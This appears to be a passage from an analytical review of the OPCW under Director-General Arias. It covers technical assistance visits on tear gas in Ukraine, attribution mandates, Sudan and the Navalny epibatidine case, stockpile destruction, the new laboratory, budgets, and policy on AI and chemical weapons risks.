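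Arias then sent a team with a written mandate. According to the OPCW (2024), the team took over the three samples on the first day, checked the Ukrainian seals and added its own packaging and seals. On the second day, it interviewed four people, with nobody else in the room except an interpreter. To confirm the chain of custody, the record of who had held each item and when, the team compared the Ukrainian paperwork with the date, time and location data in photographs and videos, and it filmed messages on witnesses' phones that showed when they had reported the grenade.

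At the OPCW's laboratory, staff divided the samples into equal portions in front of Ukrainian observers. Arias selected two outside laboratories from the OPCW's network, which analysed the portions independently. Both found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and in dark soil next to it. One laboratory also found a very low level of CS in soil from about ten metres away. The OPCW gave Ukraine the report on 18 November 2024, and Ukraine asked it to publish the report the same day.

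The procedure's obvious limit is that Ukraine, a party to the war, collected the evidence. The OPCW could check how the samples were handled after collection much more thoroughly than what had happened in the trench during the two days before. Russia focused on this point, and its foreign ministry said that the collection of evidence had violated the chain of custody, according to TASS (2024), the Russian state news agency. But the grenade was only part of the evidence, and the messages, videos and soldiers' accounts were consistent with each other.

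A second report, on 14 February 2025, confirmed CS in connection with three incidents in the same region in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The third, on 20 June, covered an attack near Mariivka on 28 February, for which there was more evidence. A Ukrainian soldier had intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone and recognised power lines across the Dnieper, towards the Russian-held bank. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away, and it crashed and caught fire. Laboratories found CS or related compounds in the two grenades beside the wreck and very low levels of CS on the drone's frame, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025).

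### Why the visits named no user

The Mariivka evidence pointed fairly clearly to Russia, but the OPCW's team referred only to "opposing troops". Arias explained in November 2025 that Ukraine had asked for help identifying chemicals. It had not asked the OPCW to establish the facts of an attack or help find the perpetrators, which would have required a different legal basis. The Secretariat had told the Council that spring that its task was "never to look at where the grenades came from" (quoted in Rozei, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, 2025).

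Russia thought even this went too far. After the third report, its mission to the OPCW argued that technical assistance did not include interviewing witnesses or "conducting investigative actions", according to TASS. This objection is weak, because the team needed witnesses to establish where the samples came from, and a laboratory result means little without that.

Arias did not always distinguish carefully between the presence of CS and its use. In July 2025 he told the Council that the first two reports had concluded that CS "was found to have been used on the front line", and he spoke of a "documented pattern of use". In October he said only that CS "was present on the battlefield", which was closer to what the teams could verify. The teams had no mandate to determine whether CS had been used, although use is the natural inference from spent grenades at several positions.

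On 7 July 2025, Ukraine asked Arias to take steps towards an independent and impartial mechanism to investigate alleged chemical attacks and identify the perpetrators. The Secretariat replied that Ukraine should discuss the idea with the other member states.

### Paragraphs 10, 19 and 20

Arias gave his fullest explanation in March 2026, basing it on three paragraphs of the 2018 decision that had created the power to name perpetrators in Syria.

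- Paragraph 10, the instruction to identify perpetrators, covers only Syria.
- Paragraph 19 stresses the "added value" of independent investigations by the Secretariat, with a view to attributing all chemical attacks. Arias read this as a principle that gave him no task.
- Paragraph 20 lets the Secretariat provide technical expertise to a state that is investigating possible chemical weapons use on its own territory and asks for help.

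An independent system for any other country would therefore need a new decision by the member states in each case. The wording supports his reading, since the states gave an instruction in paragraph 10 and expressed an opinion in paragraph 19, and they would hardly have needed to mention Syria if they had meant the power to apply everywhere. Caution also made practical sense, because Russia had denied from the start that the OPCW could attribute attacks at all, and extending the power to Ukraine without a vote would have strengthened its case.

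Paragraph 20 was the only route left. The British ambassador, Chris Rampling, supported it without reservation in his *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcoming the Secretariat's commitment to help "Ukrainian led efforts" to identify the perpetrators.

The result appeared in November 2026, four months after Arias left office. With technical help from the OPCW, Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Russian Mavic 3 drone had dropped the grenade at Illinka. The Secretariat judged that the investigators' handling of evidence met its standards, but it did not adopt the finding (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?*, 2026). Ukrainian prosecutors separately named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect and alleged that troops acting on his orders had dropped at least seven chemical grenades in the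 same area. Russia's envoy dismissed the 79-page report, saying it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026).

Paragraph 20 therefore led to an attribution in about two years, but one of the warring parties made it. In Syria, OPCW investigators had weighed the competing explanations and made the attribution themselves. Russia would probably have rejected an OPCW finding too, but undecided governments would have had more reason to trust it.

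### Russia's request

Russia asked for a technical assistance visit of its own on 7 July 2025, the same day Ukraine requested a mechanism. It wanted the OPCW to receive samples and evidence that Russia said it had collected on Ukrainian territory.

The Secretariat replied at once, met the Russian delegation on 18 July and sent written questions three days later. Russia answered on 17 September, in Russian only. The two sides then discussed further questions and a draft agreement on the legal protection of OPCW staff, which any visiting team needs. They had not settled the matter by March 2026. That November, *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reported that Moscow hoped for a visit in 2027 and cited experts who accused Western countries of obstructing the collection of evidence.

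Both sides contributed to the delay of more than a year, and the public record does not show that Arias held the request back for political reasons. Russia spent eight weeks on the first set of questions. The delay compares poorly with the third Ukrainian case, which took less than four months from incident to report, but Ukraine had already ratified an agreement on legal protection before its first visit, according to Arms Control Today.

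### Sudan

Arias's reading of his mandate had harsher consequences in Sudan. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons during the civil war. The next month Benin, Chad and Mauritania, supported by Guinea-Bissau, demanded explanations under Article IX of the Convention, which lets members question each other through the Council. Arias passed on the questions at the Council chairperson's request, and Sudan replied.

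The Secretariat monitored the allegations from The Hague but did not investigate. Arias told the Council in March 2026 that in such cases the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Paragraph 20 was of little use because it depends on a request from the state where the attack took place, which in this case was the accused. Sudan carried out its own investigation, and Rampling urged it to release the findings.

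Article IX also gave the other members a stronger tool. Any of them could demand a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW sends inspectors to another member's territory at short notice unless three quarters of the Council vote to stop it. Arias mentioned no such demand. He was right that the next step was up to the states, but he kept some discretion for himself. He said he had received no "sufficiently substantiated" request for further action, but did not tell the Council what would have been sufficient.

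### Alexei Navalny

The OPCW handled two cases involving the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the first after he fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020 and was soon in hospital in Berlin. Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance. An OPCW team took blood and urine samples, and designated laboratories confirmed a nerve agent of the Novichok group. As in Ukraine, the OPCW identified the chemical but did not say who had used it.

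Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom informed Arias that their national investigations had found epibatidine in samples from Navalny's remains. Epibatidine is a toxin that occurs naturally in a South and Central American frog. Chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s, in a failed search for new painkillers. The Convention's lists of chemicals do not name it, and its natural origin raised the question of whether it fell under the separate treaty on biological weapons.

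In his reply of 2 March, Arias said the toxin's origin was irrelevant. Under Article II of the Convention, any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxic properties. He later told the Council that two other natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are already on the Convention's strictest list, and that the biological weapons treaty could also apply.

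This interpretation of what the Convention covers was broad, although Arias interpreted his own power to investigate narrowly. It helped the five governments by confirming that the OPCW was a proper place to pursue the case. Rampling thanked him for it and called on Russia to answer the questions other states had already put to it under Article IX. Arias did not endorse the five governments' conclusion. He referred to the toxin as "reportedly identified" and told the Council that these matters were for the member states to address.

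## Destroyed stockpiles, a new laboratory and artificial intelligence

The OPCW completed its main task, overseeing the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, while its members argued over Syria and Ukraine. On 7 July 2023 a plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last munition in the declared stockpile of the United States, the last country to have one. Member states had destroyed 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under inspection since 1997, according to the OPCW (2023).

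### The end of the declared stockpiles

Arias described the result as "the work of a generation of diplomats and experts", and most of the destruction did predate him. When Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017, shortly before the Council chose him, the OPCW said that 96.3 percent of the world's stockpiles had been destroyed. That left about 2,700 tonnes, nearly all of it American. By May 2023 only about 127 tonnes remained, at two sites in Colorado and Kentucky, Dawn (2023) reported. The American programme took more than 30 years, according to VOA.

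The state that owns the weapons destroys them at its own expense and reimburses the OPCW for verification. It first declares what weapons it has and where they are, and inspectors check the declaration against the stores. The inspectors then stay at the destruction plant while it operates and use monitoring instruments to confirm how much it destroys. Destruction must be essentially irreversible, and the Convention bans dumping the weapons in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. Checks continue after the last munition is destroyed, and OPCW staff made their final visit to Blue Grass in October 2025, when they verified the disposal of waste from weapon components.

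This system covers only what a state declares. The 72,304 tonnes did not include the dozens of munitions that the OPCW found in Syria in 2026, because Assad's government had never declared them.

The total also leaves out weapons abandoned in earlier wars. Japan left large numbers in China at the end of the Second World War and is responsible for destroying them. By 31 January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, according to Arias's March statement to the Council. In November 2024 he had said more than 100,000 remained, presumably including weapons still in the ground. He told the Council that nobody should describe the period of destruction as over until China was clear of the abandoned weapons.

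Arias recalled in Diplomat Magazine's *Reflections on Eight Years of Collaborative Work* (2026) that some of the OPCW's founders had expected it to shrink to a very small Secretariat, or even close, once the declared stockpiles were gone. But it still had nearly 5,000 industrial and research facilities to monitor. In 2025, its inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants that made none of the chemicals on the Convention's control lists.

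### Adding Novichok to the lists

Those lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors must check. Schedule 1 has the strictest controls and includes sarin and sulfur mustard. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but they were not on Schedule 1 in March 2018, when someone used one in Salisbury, England, to try to kill the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal. A second poisoning followed in nearby Amesbury that summer.

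Using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon. Listing the agents would also bring them under the verification rules, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, a notice from Australia's foreign ministry. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a joint proposal to Arias on 16 October 2018 (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019).

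Russia, which Britain blamed for the Salisbury attack, objected at first. Kimball reported in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* that Russia changed its position after other states accepted its proposal to add further chemicals. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, adding several families of chemicals and some individual ones to Schedule 1.

This was the first change to the lists since the Convention entered into force. Arias's part was mainly procedural. The Secretariat evaluated the proposals, and he then notified the member states and the UN Secretary-General, which started a 180-day waiting period. States did not have to ratify the change, as he pointed out in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). The new controls took effect on 7 June 2020.

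In June 2026 Arias said that political tensions made substantive amendments to the Convention extremely difficult, but that he expected more technical changes like the Novichok ones. That precedent is encouraging because Russia and its accusers reached consensus within 14 months. But the process started only after a poisoning, and software can now generate designs for new toxic molecules much faster than 193 states can list them. For new chemicals, the Convention's general definition will probably matter more than its lists, as it did with epibatidine in 2026.

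### The Centre for Chemistry and Technology

The OPCW's old laboratory had occupied a rented building in Rijswijk, near The Hague, since 1996. The building was ageing and had no room to expand. The Secretariat began to study alternatives in 2017 and presented its case for a new building to the Conference that November, according to the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*. Arias inherited the idea from Üzümcü, but he was responsible for raising most of the money and constructing the building.

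Construction began in June 2021 in Pijnacker-Nootdorp, 12 kilometres from headquarters, and King Willem-Alexander inaugurated the Centre on 12 May 2023. Its 5,700 square metres house the laboratory, a hub for testing equipment, and training areas for inspectors and for experts from member states. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog opens new lab as end nears for deadly munitions* describes the Centre's purpose as investigating alleged attacks and checking that chemicals are used peacefully.

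The project had a budget of €33.5 million, of which the Secretariat had spent about €30.5 million by the end of May 2023, according to the OPCW (2023). Fifty-seven countries, the European Union and a few other donors, including chemical societies, gave €34.6 million for the project, which took no money from the OPCW's regular budget. The EU contributed €8.1 million, Canada about €6.6 million and the United States $7 million, together about three fifths of the total. Spain gave €260,000 and China $30,000. Russia is not on the OPCW's list of donors.

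Training is the best-documented use of the Centre. In the months before March 2026, the Centre hosted 13 of the 30 courses for staff who inspect industry, and 6 of the 36 events for experts from member states. It also hosted the first researcher on a biotoxin fellowship for African countries. In 2025 staff there began using an AI-supported platform that searches scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology.

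### Budgets and late payments

The OPCW's regular budget was €66.8 million in 2018, the year Arias took office, and €69.7 million in 2019, the first year for which he proposed one (OPCW, 2018). For 2026, his last year, the member states approved €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025). The budget therefore rose by about 24 percent over eight years. Inflation was high in 2022 and 2023, so the OPCW can hardly have gained much purchasing power.

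Arias had argued for years against freezing the budget in cash terms. In 2021 he told the Conference that inflation had eroded the OPCW's purchasing power for a decade and that its programmes "could not be maintained" on a frozen budget, as Quinn recorded. The states accepted limited adjustments for inflation in the 2022–2023 budget. In its 2025 *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the United States again called for no growth in cash terms.

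Almost all of the regular budget, €80 million in 2026, comes from compulsory contributions that the Conference sets for each member. Much of the newer work depends instead on voluntary contributions, which paid for the Centre, most of the work in Syria and an €8.2 million fund for protective equipment and training in Ukraine. Donor funding let Arias start projects that might not have passed a budget vote, but it also gave a fairly small group of mostly Western governments a large say in which projects went ahead.

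Late payment was the more immediate problem. In November 2025, 32 states were in arrears. That year, late payments forced the Secretariat to draw €3 million from its reserve fund, which has a target of only €8–9 million.

The situation was worse when Arias left. The United States, the largest contributor, had voted for the 2026 budget but had not paid its $17 million share by late September, according to a letter from the researcher Greg Koblenz and 18 other experts, reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026). In July the OPCW's financial advisers called its position "precarious" and warned that it might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August. Arias repeatedly urged governments to pay, but the missing American payment was a fifth of the annual budget.

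### From the Berlin warning to Rabat

The OPCW's interest in artificial intelligence began before Arias took office. Its Scientific Advisory Board, independent experts who advise the Director-General, discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and included a section on AI in its 2018 report. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022. Arias made the subject a political priority in 2024.

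In April of that year he invited ten outside experts to The Hague. The participants included people from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium concerned with existential risks from AI. On 28 June, at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, he called AI "perhaps the most worrying, challenging factor" among the new technologies and warned that "we will not be able to neutralise completely the risks" (Stickings, *Morocco to host talks on 'worrying' prospect of AI chemical weapons*). He argued that AI made existing weapons more precise and more lethal and so weakened disarmament.

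Also in June, the OPCW launched an AI Research Challenge to find ways AI could help with the organisation's work. The European Union and Britain paid for it, and the OPCW selected four projects.

Morocco and the OPCW then held the first global conference on AI and the Convention, in Rabat on 22–24 October 2024. Their joint press release (OPCW, 2024) gives 200 attendees, a later OPCW report gives 190, and Arias himself said "over 160" three weeks after the event. All three sources include the figure of 46 participating member states, less than a quarter of the membership. States had to pay for their own delegates.

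The participants discussed how AI could help with verification and chemical safety and how terrorists might misuse it, but they adopted no new obligations. At about the same time, the Executive Council made emerging technologies a standing agenda item. This step was modest but probably more durable than a conference, because it gave governments a regular occasion to discuss what the OPCW should do.

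### The working group's report

Arias announced in July 2024 that he would set up a working group on AI, as the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended, and established it that December. Its 15 members came from the board, universities and the technology and chemical industries. They met in The Hague and Shanghai during 2025 and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States funded the group. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in March 2026 with 16 recommendations. Arias made it available to member states before the board had formally adopted it.

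The group found that AI was already changing how chemists design molecules and plan their work. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. The group paid particular attention to two kinds of automated laboratory. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also decides which experiment to run next.

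These laboratories matter to the OPCW because governments have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, and a customer of a remote laboratory may buy neither. The group therefore recommended that the OPCW develop a list of warning signs of AI misuse for national authorities, keep track of companies that offer AI chemistry tools, and encourage them to verify their users. It noted that the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so these measures depend on persuasion.

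The group's recommendations for the OPCW's own work were more practical. It first proposed using AI in verification to convert member states' declarations into machine-readable text, translate them and make them searchable, with human experts approving every record. The OPCW still needed to digitise its old declarations and was some way from using AI to detect cheating. The group also proposed a secure chatbot, with no connection to outside networks, that could help inspectors find technical information, and urged the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers.

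### Arias's argument in June 2026

Arias gave his last long account of AI in the June 2026 interview with Diplomat Magazine. He said that it improves the laboratory's capabilities at the Centre and has uses in inspections, investigations, forensics and sampling. But he also warned that formulas for new and extremely toxic chemicals can now be generated "quickly, easily and ...", without the extensive manual research and laboratory capacity this used to take. He added that "fortunately, for the time being", turning a formula into the actual chemical "remains complicated".

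He had made the same distinction in November 2024, in *Keynote Speech by the Director-General of the OPCW* (Arias, 2024). He said that producing chemical weapons took money, special equipment and considerable expertise, which put it largely out of reach of non-state groups. He predicted that AI-powered production would "soon" be within reach of more people, although he said nobody knew exactly when. In 2026 he gave no timetable and said only that the technology could make it easier to develop and use such weapons.

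The working group's report supports Arias on formulas. It cites a well-known experiment in which researchers used a commercial drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that the model predicted would be very toxic. The experiment is good evidence for the first half of Arias's argument but has little bearing on the second, because the researchers did not make the substances.

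The group was more specific than Arias about the obstacles to production, which included the need for practical know-how, materials, equipment and supply chains. AI mainly reduces the need for know-how, while remote laboratories could in principle spare a user from handling materials or running equipment. The group found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but were becoming cheaper to operate and easier to access. These findings are consistent with Arias's view that production remains hard, but they also suggest that this could change, as his phrase "for the time being" implied.

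Arias claimed somewhat more for the benefits of AI than the evidence supported. He said AI was already improving the laboratory, whereas the group mostly described what AI could do and recommended that the Secretariat evaluate or develop models for identifying chemicals. The only tool in use at the Centre that he had described to the Council in March was the platform for following new technology.

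Outside assessments from 2025 were less alarming than his Berlin speech. According to the OPCW report's summary, Tobias and Wahab reviewed self-driving laboratories in *Royal Society Open Science* and judged the safety and security concerns manageable if humans remain clearly accountable and cybersecurity is strong. They also thought the technology's long-term course hard to predict. *Documenting Cloud Labs*, a RAND paper that the group cites, warned that remote laboratories could help weapon-makers if they lacked safeguards. It identified only 15 organisations running such laboratories. With so few providers, persuading most of them to check their customers is a realistic goal.

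Such checks would not help with the danger that Arias stressed most in the interview, a small hidden laboratory with its own equipment. He pointed out that automation lets a laboratory run with very few staff, so fewer people might reveal what it is doing, and that 3D printing lets its owners make equipment locally and avoid trade controls. No commercial provider would have the chance to refuse its orders, and the OPCW routinely inspects only facilities that states have declared.
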